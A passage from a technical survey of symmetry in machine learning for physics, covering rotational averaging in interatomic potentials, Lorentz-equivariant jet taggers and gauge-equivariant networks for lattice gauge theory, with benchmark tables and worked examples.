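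Models of atoms in a material need a similar scheme in three dimensions. An early version of the DeepMD potential defined each atom's axes by its two nearest neighbours, so the predictions jumped whenever a different atom became one of those two. Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2023), in *Smooth, exact rotational symmetrization for deep learning on point clouds*, instead define a set of axes from each pair of neighbours and take a weighted average of the predictions. A pair's weight goes to zero as either neighbour approaches the cutoff distance, or as the two neighbours line up with the central atom.

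With 30 neighbours there are 870 ordered pairs, so Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti choose pairs using a shorter cutoff, a little beyond the second-nearest neighbour. They train the network with random rotations and apply the weighted average only when making predictions. Langer and colleagues explain that message passing complicates the scheme, because neighbouring atoms have different axes and the messages between them would need converting. Treating everything that can influence an atom as one large neighbourhood avoids the conversion but takes much more computation, so they used a plain grid of rotations in their own tests.

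Another approach, used in *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025), is to pick the pose that maximises a quantity computed by the prediction network itself. When two poses tie, they give the same maximum, so it doesn't jump when the chosen pose switches. Its slope can still change abruptly at a tie, so this alone would not guarantee that a potential gives smooth forces.

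### Effects on accuracy

Dym and colleagues measured how much continuity helps, using permutations instead of rotations. They turned each handwritten digit into 100 points in random order and trained a network that depends on the order of its inputs. It recognised 25.5% of test digits. Sorting the points from left to right, a discontinuous standard order, raised this to 85.6%. Weighted frames reached 88.4% to 88.7% with 25 sampled orders per digit, but only about 75% with one. Averaging over 25 completely random orders gave 22.6%, since 25 is a negligible fraction of the possible orders.

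To test rotations, Puny and colleagues trained networks to estimate the direction perpendicular to the surface at each point of three-dimensional shapes. They scored each prediction as one minus the squared cosine of its angle to the true direction, so a perfect score is zero. The table gives results for two standard point-cloud networks, PointNet and DGCNN, on randomly rotated shapes.

| Network | Training shapes | Random rotations in training | Frame averaging |
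|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 10,000 | 0.258 | 0.161 |
| PointNet | 100,000 | 0.231 | 0.149 |
| DGCNN | 10,000 | 0.121 | 0.071 |
| DGCNN | 100,000 | 0.112 | 0.071 |

Frame averaging with 10,000 shapes gave lower errors than augmentation with 100,000. PointNet's gain came only partly from handling rotated tests. When Puny and colleagues trained and tested on unrotated shapes, frame averaging still reduced PointNet's error from 0.207 to 0.158 with 10,000 shapes, but it hardly changed DGCNN's. In predicting the later positions of five charged particles, a frame-averaged network had a squared error of 0.0057, compared with 0.0071 for the next best model.

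Results on molecules are less uniform. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) gives each atom its own axes and converts messages between them. On QM9, a standard set of small molecules, its models were competitive in accuracy and ran four to five times as fast as Equiformer, a widely used constrained transformer. On another dataset, the same network trained with augmentation instead had lower error when data were scarce, but its error fell more slowly as data were added. This is the opposite of the usual expectation that built-in symmetry helps most with few examples. The theorems on averaging don't rule this out, because they compare a trained model with its own average, not two separately trained networks.

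For a large potential that has already learned the symmetry well, averaging has a modest effect on most tasks and a larger one on the shapes of crystals. Bigi and colleagues tested a 730-million-parameter version of PET on the Matbench Discovery tasks, with and without averaging over a grid of rotations. This model can compute forces as the slope of its energy or predict them directly.

| Forces | Averaged over rotations | Correctly classified as stable or unstable | Deviation of relaxed structures | Error in heat conduction |
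|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the energy | No | 97.5% | 0.070 | 0.119 |
| From the energy | Yes | 97.7% | 0.060 | 0.119 |
| Predicted directly | No | 97.3% | 0.099 | 0.216 |
| Predicted directly | Yes | 97.6% | 0.072 | 0.197 |

### Leftover error in molecular dynamics

A small symmetry error matters if it accumulates during a simulation. Langer and colleagues first simulated one water molecule in a vacuum with their PET model. The angular momentum of an isolated molecule should stay constant, but its direction slowly turned because the predicted energy depended slightly on the molecule's orientation, which produced a false torque. This torque was almost perpendicular to the angular momentum, so the magnitude hardly changed. Averaging over 36 rotations greatly slowed the turning.

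At a constant 300 kelvin, the molecule was also more likely to point in some directions than others, and the energy difference between directions was a fraction of its thermal energy. With the averaged model, this difference fell to the level of statistical noise.

In the liquid, the symmetry error had no measurable effect. Langer and colleagues simulated 512 molecules for a nanosecond and found no preferred direction. The distances between molecules and the rates at which they moved and turned were the same with and without averaging. In nine ice structures, averaging changed the forces by less than 1 meV/Å, compared with typical forces of about 1,000 meV/Å. These tests covered one model and one substance, and Langer and colleagues warn that no amount of testing can rule out rare cases in which such a model gives grossly unphysical results.

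A simulation can remove the bias with one network run per step instead of 36 by randomly rotating the whole system before each step. The errors then point in different directions and average out over time. Each rotation slightly changes the predicted energy, and this noise would gradually heat or cool the system, so Langer and colleagues added a gentle thermostat, an algorithm that keeps the temperature steady. In liquid water, the results were indistinguishable from those of the averaged model, and the atoms' average kinetic energy stayed within 0.2 kelvin of the target.

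The orientation-dependent part of the energy changes slowly, so the second method runs the ordinary model at every step and corrects it with the 36-rotation average only at every tenth step. Ten steps then take 46 model runs instead of 360.

### Crystals that lose their symmetry

Relaxation moves the atoms of a crystal and adjusts its cell until the forces and stresses vanish. The output of a constrained model has every symmetry of its input, so a crystal keeps all its symmetries as it relaxes. With an unconstrained model, small errors can push the atoms off their symmetric positions.

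The consequences can be large, as they are for titanium. At high temperatures its atoms form a body-centred cubic crystal, but thermal motion stabilises this structure, and calculations without it favour a hexagonal one. In a constrained model, the forces in the cubic crystal are exactly zero and the stress is equal in all directions, so relaxation can't leave the cubic structure, even though it is unstable without thermal motion. When Bigi and colleagues relaxed the same crystal with PET, small errors in the stress made it deform into a nearly face-centred cubic structure. The hexagonal crystal, which is stable, changed only slightly.

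Averaging over a grid of rotations and inversions reduced the error in titanium but did not eliminate it, so the cubic crystal still deformed, but later. If the crystal's symmetry is known, averaging the predictions over the 48 rotations and reflections that map this kind of cubic crystal onto itself removes every force and stress that would break its symmetry. However, letting an unstable structure deform may be useful, because a search for stable materials should not end there.

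Bigi and colleagues then relaxed 256,963 crystals and checked how many kept their original symmetry. The result depends on the tolerance, the maximum distance allowed between atoms and their symmetric positions.

| Forces | Tolerance 0.01 Å | Tolerance 0.1 Å |
|---|---|---|
| From the energy | 70% | 88% |
| Predicted directly | 16% | 81% |
| Predicted directly, averaged over rotations and inversions | 77% | not reported |

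With directly predicted forces, averaging raised the number of crystals that kept their symmetry at the strict tolerance from about 41,000 to 198,000. Most of the crystals that failed had moved by less than a tenth of an ångström, so a looser tolerance also recovers most of them.

Small distortions can still mislead automated software, which often uses the symmetry it detects in a crystal to decide which vibrations to calculate. After relaxation with direct forces, the software classified hexagonal titanium as orthorhombic, a less symmetric type, at a tolerance of 0.01 Å, and as hexagonal at 0.1 Å. With forces derived from the energy, the slightly distorted crystal had almost the same vibrations as the symmetric one. Vibrations are calculated by moving an atom slightly and measuring how the forces change. Bigi and colleagues found that moving the atom in both directions and taking the difference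 can more than halve the error of unconstrained models, because some of the inconsistencies cancel.

### Energy conservation is a separate constraint

Making a model symmetric does not make it conserve energy. In the plane, the force field F(x, y) = (−y, x) is exactly equivariant under rotation, but it pushes particles anticlockwise around the origin. A particle that goes once around a circle of radius 1 in that direction gains 2π units of energy, so no energy function can produce this field. Conversely, the energy E = x² depends on orientation, but forces computed from its gradient conserve energy exactly. Langer and colleagues' PET model also computed forces from an energy that depended on orientation, so the isolated water molecule rotated incorrectly but kept its energy, apart from errors due to rounding and the finite time step.

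Rotational averaging therefore can't fully repair directly predicted forces. In the titanium calculations, these forces gave significantly different vibrations even after Bigi and colleagues subtracted the net force on the crystal and made atom A's response to moving atom B equal to B's response to moving A. Because direct forces are two to three times faster to compute, Bigi and colleagues still recommend them for a first stage of training, as in eSEN, or for most steps of a simulation that regularly corrects them with forces computed from the energy.

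## Lorentz and gauge symmetry in particle physics

Rotations preserve the distance between two atoms, so an interatomic potential can safely use distances as inputs. The particles produced in a collision move at close to the speed of light, and observers in relative motion disagree about their energies and the angles between them. In special relativity, all these observers agree on the Minkowski inner product of two particles' four-momenta.

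### The Lorentz group

The *Lorentz group* contains rotations and boosts to a viewpoint moving at constant velocity. It needs both, because two boosts in different directions combine into a boost and a rotation. Physicists describe a particle by its *four-momentum* (E, p_x, p_y, p_z), its energy followed by its momentum. They choose units in which the speed of light is 1, so that energy, momentum and mass all have the same unit, here the GeV (a billion electronvolts). A boost along z at a fraction β of the speed of light gives

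E′ = γ(E − βp_z), p_z′ = γ(p_z − βE), with γ = 1/√(1 − β²).

Every Lorentz transformation preserves the *Minkowski product* of two four-momenta,

⟨p, q⟩ = E_p E_q − p_x q_x − p_y q_y − p_z q_z.

The product of a particle's four-momentum with itself is its mass squared. For several particles, the product of their total four-momentum with itself is the square of their *invariant mass*. The table shows two massless particles before and after a boost at β = 0.6, for which γ = 1.25.

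| | Before (GeV) | After (GeV) |
|---|---|---|
| First particle | (5, 3, 0, 4) | (3.25, 3, 0, 1.25) |
| Second particle | (5, −3, 0, 4) | (3.25, −3, 0, 1.25) |
| Sum | (10, 0, 0, 8) | (6.5, 0, 0, 2.5) |
| Angle between them | 74° | 135° |
| Invariant mass | √(100 − 64) = 6 | √(42.25 − 6.25) = 6 |

If a particle of mass 6 GeV decayed into these two, any observer could recover its mass from them.

Boosts have no uniform probability distribution, so one can't average evenly over all of them as one can over rotations. A boost at a fraction β of the speed of light has a rapidity of ½ ln((1 + β)/(1 − β)), and the rapidities of successive boosts in the same direction add. A boost at 0.6 of the speed of light has a rapidity of 0.69, so two in a row have 1.39, which corresponds to 0.88 of the speed of light. Because rapidity has no upper limit, a uniform distribution would have to give equal probability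 to infinitely many intervals (0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and so on), and those probabilities can't add up to 1.

Data augmentation must therefore use a limited range of boosts. The theorems on averaging assume that all poses are equally likely, so they don't cover the full Lorentz group. Designers of Lorentz-equivariant networks have relied on constrained layers and canonicalisation, which don't require averaging.

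### Jets

Quarks and gluons produced in collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN quickly turn into sprays of other particles, called *jets*. *Jet tagging* means working out which particle started a jet. A top quark, for example, often decays into three quarks, which leave three clumps of particles whose combined mass is close to the top quark's. Jets from light quarks and gluons usually have a single clump.

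A tagger receives the four-momenta of up to about a hundred particles, sometimes with other measurements, and returns a probability for each type of jet. Most recent taggers are transformers, which compute a score for every pair of particles that determines how strongly one particle's features affect the other's. Physicists often measure a tagger by its *background rejection*. A rejection of 500 at 50% efficiency means that when the tagger accepts half of the true top jets, it accepts one in 500 of the other jets.

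### Pairwise masses, four-vectors and local frames

The Particle Transformer (ParT) uses four physical quantities in its pair scores, all of which are unchanged by a boost along the beam. According to *Virtues and Vices of Equivariant Transformers* (Favaro, Plehn and colleagues, 2026), ParT computes these for every pair of particles: the squared invariant mass, the angular separation ΔR, ΔR multiplied by the smaller of the two momenta transverse to the beam, and the smaller transverse momentum divided by the sum of the two.

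Only the invariant mass is unchanged by every boost. If the beam runs along z, both particles in the example have a transverse momentum of 3 GeV. A boost along x at 0.6 times the speed of light changes these momenta to 0 and 7.5 GeV, while the invariant mass stays at 6 GeV. ParT also uses each particle's own features, which depend on the reference frame, so it is an unconstrained model with some invariant inputs.

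L-GATr, the Lorentz-equivariant Geometric Algebra Transformer, carries features that transform with the viewpoint, much as NequIP's features rotate with the atoms. Each feature has 16 components. One is a plain number, four form a four-vector, and six describe an oriented plane in space and time. The remaining five are another four-vector and another number, which behave differently under reflection. Petitjean, Plehn and colleagues (2026), in *Economical Jet Taggers*, introduced L-GATr-slim, which keeps only plain numbers and ordinary four-vectors. Its layers use three kinds of operation on the vectors:

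- A linear layer can add four-vectors and multiply each by a learned number, but it can't treat the four components differently.
- A non-linear function acts on the Minkowski product of two vectors, and the result rescales a third.
- The score for a pair of particles includes the Minkowski products of their vectors.

If those vectors are the momenta of two massless particles, the product is half their squared invariant mass, or 18 in the example above. The network can therefore compute ParT's most useful input itself.

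The components that L-GATr-slim omits seem to matter little for tagging. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *What Do Lorentz-Equivariant Jet Taggers Learn?*, set the six plane components of trained L-GATr networks to zero. The score for identifying top quarks fell by 0.001, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained without these components did as well as the standard one.

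LLoCa, short for Lorentz Local Canonicalization, can make any network for sets of particles equivariant by giving every particle its own frame of reference. Spinner, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Lorentz Local Canonicalization*, construct and use the frames as follows:

1. A small network computes positive weights from the Minkowski products of the particles' momenta. It uses them to form three weighted sums of momenta for each particle.
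2. The first sum defines a boost to the viewpoint from which that sum has no momentum. Positive weights guarantee that such a viewpoint exists.
3. The other two sums, after this boost, define three spatial axes, by the same construction that fixes a molecule's pose from two vectors.
4. The main network processes each particle's features as seen in its own frame, where they are invariant.
5. When one particle sends a message to another, the network converts the message from the sender's frame to the receiver's.

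The last step has a large effect. Spinner and colleagues trained transformers to predict an *amplitude*, which determines how likely a collision is to have a particular outcome and is exactly Lorentz invariant. In the collisions they studied, a quark and an antiquark produced a Z boson and four gluons.

| Transformer | Mean squared error (× 10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 11.9 |
| One learned frame shared by all particles | 5.9 |
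| A frame per particle, messages of plain numbers only | 54.0 |
| A frame per particle, messages of four-vectors only | 2.0 |
| A frame per particle, plain numbers and four-vectors | 1.5 |

The third network obeys the symmetry exactly but has more than four times the error of the unconstrained one. Its particles exchange only plain numbers, which can't convey a direction from one particle's frame to another's. *Lorentz-Equivariance without Limitations* (Favaro, Gerhartz and colleagues, 2026) also reports a drastic loss of accuracy with such messages.

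Spinner and colleagues also compared the best version with the same transformer trained on randomly transformed copies of the data. Augmentation gave the lower error when training data were scarce, and the constrained network did when they were plentiful. This reversed the usual expectation, as did the results for molecular models that used local frames. With plentiful data, augmentation did no better than ordinary training, which suggests that the unconstrained network was then limited by its capacity to represent the amplitude.

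### The beam and the detector

Scattering amplitudes obey the full Lorentz symmetry, but recorded jets don't. The proton beams single out a direction, which leaves only rotations about the beam and boosts along it. The detector has a fixed position and shape, and its response depends on a particle's energy in the laboratory, so after detection no continuous symmetry holds exactly. Selecting jets by their transverse momentum also breaks the full symmetry. An exactly Lorentz-invariant tagger would have to ignore the beam direction, the detector's effects and the jet's transverse momentum.

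Constrained taggers handle the problem by taking fixed *reference vectors* as extra inputs, usually the time direction (1, 0, 0, 0) and a vector along the beam. The Minkowski product of the time direction with the first particle above is the particle's energy, 5 GeV. If the boost along z acts only on the particle, the product becomes 3.25 GeV, so the network can distinguish the two situations. If the reference vector is boosted too, it becomes (1.25, 0, 0, −0.75), and the product is 1.25 × 3.25 + 0.75 × 1.25 = 5 GeV again. The layers are therefore still exactly equivariant, and the network learns how much to use the reference vectors. If it ignored them, its output would be invariant.

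Favaro and colleagues point out that this makes constrained taggers less distinct from unconstrained ones. Constrained taggers learn how a known symmetry breaks, whereas unconstrained ones learn the broken symmetry from scratch. A designer could instead build in only symmetry under rotations about the beam, which the reference vectors leave intact, but Spinner and colleagues note that networks with Lorentz-equivariant inner layers and reference vectors do better.

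### Matched taggers on 100 million jets

Favaro and colleagues trained four designs on each of three simulated datasets of about 100 million jets, and a fifth, ParT, on two of them. They matched the designs in size and gave each one 512 million training examples, about five passes through the data. Most designs came in five sizes, from about 40,000 to more than 40 million parameters. They then fitted each design's test loss by

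loss = L∞ + B / N^β,

where N is the number of parameters and L∞ estimates the loss of an infinitely large network trained in the same way.

The ATLAS dataset contains top-quark and light-quark jets from a full simulation of one of the LHC's detectors, and gives only the particles' momenta. JetClass has ten types of jet and adds particle types and the displacement of each track from the collision point. JetSet is for *flavour tagging*, which means identifying jets from bottom and charm quarks, and gives 19 further measurements per particle. The table shows the fitted L∞.

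| Design | ATLAS top tagging | JetClass | JetSet flavour tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 0.2335 | 0.4030 | 0.4203 |
| ParT | 0.2222 | 0.3716 | not tested |
| LLoCa transformer | 0.2251 | 0.3754 | 0.4208 |
| L-GATr | 0.2210 | 0.3710 | 0.4207 |
| L-GATr-slim | 0.2196 | 0.3706 | 0.4198 |

L-GATr-slim's fitted loss limit is 6% below the plain transformer's on top tagging, 8% below on JetClass and 0.1% below on flavour tagging. The first two gaps are probably larger as a share of the avoidable loss, because some jets of different types are indistinguishable to any tagger, which makes some loss unavoidable. On JetClass the plain transformer has the largest scaling exponent, 0.70 against 0.55 for L-GATr-slim, but this only means that its loss approaches a higher limit faster.

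ParT gets most of the gain without being strictly equivariant, so much of the benefit seems to come from easy access to invariant masses, and strict equivariance may account for less. The fits vary only network size, so they don't show whether the plain transformer would catch up if trained on more jets.

How much symmetry helps depends on which information identifies the jet. Bottom quarks travel a short distance before decaying, so displaced tracks are the main clue in flavour tagging. Every network receives these measurements as plain numbers, and all the designs perform about equally. On JetClass, Petitjean and colleagues found that L-GATr-slim rejected 64% more background than a plain transformer of the same size for top quarks decaying to three quarks (40,113 against 24,390 at 50% efficiency), but only 13% more for Higgs bosons decaying to two bottom quarks. Favaro and colleagues found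 the largest gap between designs when they gave the networks only momenta.

They also tested whether symmetry makes a tagger more robust, using top-tagging samples from other simulation programs and samples with altered detector settings. The constrained taggers rejected more background than the unconstrained ones in every test, but their rejection varied between simulation programs by a similar or slightly larger fraction. The samples were small and the results noisy, but they give no sign that Lorentz symmetry makes a tagger less sensitive to errors in the simulation.

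### The computation a tagger needs

A more accurate tagger is useful at the LHC only if it is fast enough, and much of the computing there will still run on ordinary processors (CPUs). The table shows networks of one to two million parameters on JetClass, after Favaro and colleagues optimised each network's code.

| Design | Accuracy | Operations per jet | Training time on one graphics processor |
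|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 85.5% | 210 million | 9 hours |
| ParT | 86.1% | 211 million | 19 hours |
| LLoCa transformer | 86.4% | 219 million | 12 hours |
| L-GATr-slim | 86.6% | 329 million | 16 hours |
| L-GATr | 86.5% | 1,999 million | 57 hours |

These networks have similar sizes, but a larger plain transformer might perform better within the same time budget. On top tagging and JetClass, the plain transformer had the lowest loss under about a millisecond per jet on a CPU, and L-GATr-slim had the lowest loss above that. On flavour tagging, the plain transformer was the best choice up to about 10 milliseconds. The plain transformer and ParT could also use 16-bit numbers on graphics processors without losing accuracy, but the constrained designs lost too much accuracy and had to stay at 32 bits.

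### A small benchmark and a very large model

The oldest standard test of top tagging has only 1.2 million training jets. The table shows that pre-training on a larger dataset helps considerably. The values after ± are the spread over repeated training runs.

| Tagger | Parameters | Pre-training jets | Rejection at 50% efficiency | Rejection at 30% efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 2.0 million | none | 389 ± 6 | 1,613 ± 118 |
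| L-GATr-slim | 2.0 million | none | 546 ± 7 | 2,264 ± 93 |
| ParT | 2.1 million | 100 million | 691 ± 15 | 2,766 ± 130 |
| L-GATr-slim | 2.0 million | 100 million | 655 ± 5 | 2,927 ± 70 |
| L-GATr-slim | 48 million | 100 million | 693 ± 17 | 3,062 ± 84 |
| OmniLearned-L | 423 million | 1,058 million | 688 ± 9 | 3,486 ± 157 |

Without pre-training, L-GATr-slim rejects 40% more background than the plain transformer at 30% efficiency. OmniLearned-L, a very large unconstrained model, matches the best constrained tagger at 50% efficiency and beats it at 30%. It has about nine times as many parameters and trained on ten times as many jets, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size, data and symmetry. The result shows that an unconstrained model can make up for the missing symmetry, though using much more computation.

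The differences between the top models in the table are based on few jets. The test set has 400,000 jets, half of them background, so a rejection of 3,486 means that about 57 background jets were wrongly accepted, and a rejection of 3,062 means about 65. When Petitjean and colleagues trained ParT from scratch with the settings they used for L-GATr-slim, ParT's rejection at 30% efficiency rose from 1,602 to 1,808, so part of the usual gap between the two models comes from their training settings.

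### Taggers tested on boosted jets

Agarwal and colleagues measured how closely trained taggers obey Lorentz symmetry. They applied five random Lorentz transformations to each of 200 jets and recorded the relative change in the network's output before its conversion to a probability.

| Tagger | Average change in output | Score on ordinary test jets |
|---|---|---|
| L-GATr-slim | 0.4% | 0.9867 |
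| L-GATr | 0.5% | 0.9869 |
| LLoCa transformer | about 13% | 0.9867 |
| Plain transformer | about 120% | 0.9856 |
| ParT | about 334% | 0.9857 |

The unconstrained taggers are almost as accurate as the others on ordinary jets but are far from learning the full symmetry. ParT's output changes most in the symmetry test, even though its inputs include invariant masses. Some changes exceed 100%, partly because the test divides by the original output, which can be close to zero.

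Agarwal and colleagues boosted the reference vectors along with the jet when they tested the two L-GATr models. The models' small errors therefore confirm that the layers work as designed, but not that the taggers would give the same answer for a faster jet in a real detector. Agarwal and colleagues attribute LLoCa's larger error to rounding when it constructs its frames. They don't describe boosting the reference vectors for LLoCa, so fixed reference vectors might also contribute to its error.

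### A separate transformation at every point

The force that binds quarks acts on a property called colour. This force has a gauge symmetry, so physicists can choose the three colour axes separately at every point in space and time.

To simulate this force, physicists replace space and time with a grid, or lattice. Each link between neighbouring sites carries a matrix that converts colour from one site's axes to the other's. If Ω_x is the change of axes at site x, the link matrix U from x to y becomes Ω_x U Ω_y†, where † marks the inverse of such a matrix.

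In a simpler theory, each site has a single angle and each link stores a difference between angles. The table lists the four links around a square with corners A, B, C and D, before and after turning the axes at B by 40 degrees, to show what stays fixed.

| Link | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 30° | −10° |
| B to C | 50° | 90° |
| C to D | −20° | −20° |
| D to A | 10° | 10° |
| Sum around the square | 70° | 70° |

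Turning the axes at B lowers one link and raises the next by the same amount, so their sum does not change. When the links are matrices, multiplying them in order around a closed path cancels the changes of axes at every site except the starting one. Taking the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, removes that remaining change. The result, called a *Wilson loop*, does not depend on the choice of axes at each site, just as the distances between atoms do not depend on how a molecule is oriented.

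A change of colour axes at one site has eight parameters, so the symmetry group on a lattice of 8 × 8 × 8 × 16 sites has 65,536, compared with three for rotations in space. Transformed copies of the data could therefore cover only a negligible part of an orbit. However, the group has a uniform distribution, and the standard simulations generate all gauge versions of a field with equal probability, so the condition that fails for boosts holds here.

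### Networks that carry over to larger lattices

An ordinary convolution breaks gauge symmetry because it adds numbers from neighbouring sites that use different axes. One remedy is to give the network Wilson loops as inputs. But in *Gauge-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Lattice Gauge Theories*, Rayat, Li and Chern (2026) point out that no finite set of small loops fully describes a matrix-valued field, much as distances alone fail to distinguish some molecules.

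*Lattice gauge equivariant convolutional neural networks* (Favoni, Ipp and colleagues, 2020) presents the L-CNN, a network that builds larger loops itself. It starts with the loop around each grid square, stored as a matrix at one corner. To combine this with a neighbour's matrix W, it expresses W in the local axes by computing UWU†, then adds the results with learned weights. Multiplying two matrices at the same site joins their loops into a larger one. Each round can double the enclosed area, so four rounds are enough to build a 4 × 4 loop from single squares.

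Favoni and colleagues tested the design on a two-dimensional lattice with a simpler colour group. They trained the networks on 10,000 fields on an 8 × 8 lattice to predict Wilson loops of several sizes. They also trained 2,680 ordinary convolutional networks, with up to about 100,000 parameters, and gave them the single-square loops as inputs. The best ordinary networks predicted only the smallest loops adequately. For 4 × 4 loops, they returned the average of the training data whatever the input. The L-CNNs were accurate for every loop size and stayed accurate, without retraining, on lattices of up to 64 × 64 sites.

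Favoni and colleagues say translation symmetry explains the transfer to larger lattices. The ordinary networks also had that symmetry, so gauge symmetry doesn't explain the transfer. The ordinary networks failed on large loops even at the training size, so they had little accuracy to carry over. The task also suits the L-CNN especially well. Its layers multiply matrices along paths, which is how a Wilson loop is defined, while an ordinary network must learn matrix multiplication from examples. The experiment therefore measures the combined benefit of the symmetry and the built-in matrix operations.

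The ordinary networks learned approximate gauge invariance. Random changes of axes altered their predictions only moderately, but changes that Favoni and colleagues chose to cause errors altered them drastically.

*Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) reports the same contrast between the two kinds of network. It also describes L-CNNs that learned how a field changes under a standard smoothing procedure and generalised well to much longer smoothing times than those in the training data. Generative models now also use gauge-equivariant layers. *Generalizable Equivariant Diffusion Models for Non-Abelian Lattice Gauge Theory* (Aarts, Habibi and colleagues, 2026) uses L-CNNs to generate new field configurations.

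A more practical test is solving the equation for quarks moving through a given field, which takes up most of the computation in many lattice studies. Solvers approach the answer step by step and need fewer steps with a *preconditioner*, an approximate inverse of the equation. The best existing one, multigrid, has to be set up again for every field. In *A novel gauge-equivariant neural-network architecture for preconditioners in lattice QCD*, Pfahler, Knüttel and colleagues (2026) trained a gauge-equivariant network on a single field on an 8 × 8 × 8 × 16 lattice. Without retraining, it worked on other fields of the same size, and on a lattice twice as long in every direction, as well on average as networks trained specifically for those cases.

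On the small lattice, such networks cut the work by more than a factor of ten in the hardest cases. On the larger one, they reduced it only slightly, and hardly at all for one type of field. This was true even of networks trained on that lattice, so their design seems to limit the reduction there. Multigrid remained better on the larger lattice. The study did not compare these networks with ordinary ones.

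## When the data or the target lack the symmetry

The gauge symmetry in lattice simulations is exact, but in many other applications the assumed symmetry does not hold completely. For jets, for example, the beam and the detector break it. Either the data or the target can lack the symmetry, and the two cases affect a model differently.

*Functional symmetry breaking* means that the true relation between input and output does not fully obey the symmetry. For example, a molecule in an external electric field has a different energy when it points along the field than against it, and gravity makes hot smoke rise in one direction only. *Distributional symmetry breaking* means that the relation obeys the symmetry but some poses are more common than others in the data. Crystal databases, for example, often store crystals in a conventional orientation, although a crystal's energy is the same in every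 orientation.

An exactly symmetric model is wrong when the target itself lacks the symmetry (functional breaking). When only the data distribution lacks it (distributional breaking), the model is still correct, but it may be less accurate than one that exploits the poses most common in the data.

### The error a symmetric model cannot remove

The stretched water molecule has an energy of 4.5 kcal/mol in all four quarter-turn poses. Suppose an electric field lowers the energy by 0.3 when the molecule points along the field, raises it by 0.3 when it points against the field, and has no effect when it lies across the field. The energies are then 4.2, 4.5, 4.8 and 4.5. An invariant model that doesn't receive the field as an input must predict the same energy for all four poses. The best choice is 4.5, which is wrong by 0.3 in two poses no matter how much training data the model gets.

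Wang, Walters and Yu (2022) proved the general version in *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics*. They measure a target f's departure from symmetry by the largest difference between f(gx) and g f(x), which is 0.6 in this example. Any exactly equivariant model must have an error of at least half that difference on some input. In the example, if the model's errors at x and gx were both below 0.3, the two true energies would both be less than 0.3 from the same prediction, so they would differ by less than 0.6.

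Building in a symmetry can help even when the symmetry is only approximate. *Certified World Models* (2026) tested this on a simulated particle with potential energy ½(x² + (1 + 2β)y²), which has rotational symmetry only when β is zero. A network constrained to have this symmetry and an ordinary network were trained on a wedge of directions and tested on the full circle. At β = 0, the constrained network's error outside the wedge was 68 to 320 times lower than the ordinary network's. The constrained network's error rose smoothly as β grew, and it lost its advantage when the measured asymmetry reached 0.01 to 0.06, depending on the random seed.

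### Supplying the field as an input

When the field is known, the simplest fix is to give it to the network as an extra input vector, as jet taggers do with the beam direction. Rotating the molecule and the field together leaves the energy unchanged, so the energy is an exactly symmetric function of the two. The alternative is to build in only the symmetry under rotation about the field's axis, as is done for jets with the beam axis.

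A model can learn a field that nobody has measured. *Equivariant Sheaf Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2023 method, Latent Field Discovery, that does this for systems of interacting objects. The method combines an equivariant model of the interactions with a second network that represents the field over all of space, and learns both from the objects' observed motion.

### Relaxed weight sharing

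Wang, Walters and Yu instead let the network depart from the symmetry by a learned amount. Their *relaxed* group convolution multiplies each turned copy of a filter by its own learned weight, and the layer is exactly equivariant if all the weights are equal. Suppose the four copies of the earlier 3 × 3 filter have weights of 1.2, 1, 0.8 and 1. A patch with a bright right column now produces (3.6, 0, −2.4, 0) instead of (3, 0, −3, 0). Turning the patch by 90 degrees produces (0, 3, 0, −3), which is no longer the first list shifted by one place.

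To allow larger departures from the symmetry, the layer can use several filters and mix them differently in each orientation. Three filters worked best in most of their experiments. A penalty on differences between the mixing weights keeps the network close to the symmetry unless breaking it fits the data better. They made a similar change to steerable filters.

They tested the method on simulated smoke and on measurements of air velocity in a NASA jet. In the smoke data, the position of the source and the direction of the buoyant force had exact quarter-turn symmetry, but the strength of the force depended on the source's position. The table gives the error of forecasts 20 steps ahead, averaged over three training runs. The relaxed network here uses steerable filters.

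| Network | Smoke, later times | Smoke, new simulations | Jet, later times | Jet, new regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional | 1.21 | 1.10 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Exact rotational symmetry | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Relaxed rotational symmetry | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

On the jet, relaxing the symmetry lowered the error by 19% at later times and by 41% in new regions. The exactly symmetric network did worse than the ordinary one in new regions, though the ordinary network's error varied by about 0.06 between runs. Relaxing the rescaling symmetry helped less, lowering the jet errors only from 0.15 to 0.14 and from 0.16 to 0.15. On ocean currents, Wang, Walters and Yu found almost no difference between ordinary, relaxed and exactly symmetric networks.

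*Approximate Equivariance via Projection-based Regularisation* (2026) describes another way to relax a symmetry, a 2021 method by Finzi and colleagues that adds a small unconstrained pathway alongside a constrained network. The extra pathway can also represent symmetric functions, so its weights can duplicate what the constrained network does. On the smoke data, this method had errors of 0.96 and 0.83, between those of the relaxed and ordinary networks.

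After training, the relaxed weights also indicate which symmetries the data break. *Discovering Symmetry Breaking in Physical Systems with Relaxed Group Convolution* (Wang, Hofgard and colleagues, 2023) trained a network on a simulated pendulum, with one weight for time running forwards and one for time running backwards. The two weights stayed equal without friction but differed with it. In a flow between two walls, the weights for different positions varied most near the walls, where the flow depends most on position.

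### Symmetric inputs and phase transitions

The output of an equivariant model keeps every symmetry of its input, even if the training data contain less symmetric outputs, because if gx = x, then g f(x) = f(gx) = f(x). Water's dipole moment likewise keeps the symmetries of the molecule. Smidt, Geiger and Miller (2020), in *Finding Symmetry-Breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks*, connect this to Curie's principle that any asymmetry in an effect must already exist in its causes.

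Smidt and colleagues trained two networks constrained to respect symmetry. One quickly learned to deform a rectangle into a square, but the other never learned to deform a square into a rectangle. Suppose a corner of the square at (1, 1) should move to (1.2, 0.8). Swapping x and y leaves the square and this corner unchanged, so the predicted position must also stay the same under the swap and therefore lie on the diagonal. The point on the diagonal nearest to the target is (1, 1), so the best the network can do is leave the corner where it is, 0.28 from the target. When the network output a pattern over directions instead of one position, it gave equal weight to a rectangle along x and a rectangle along y.

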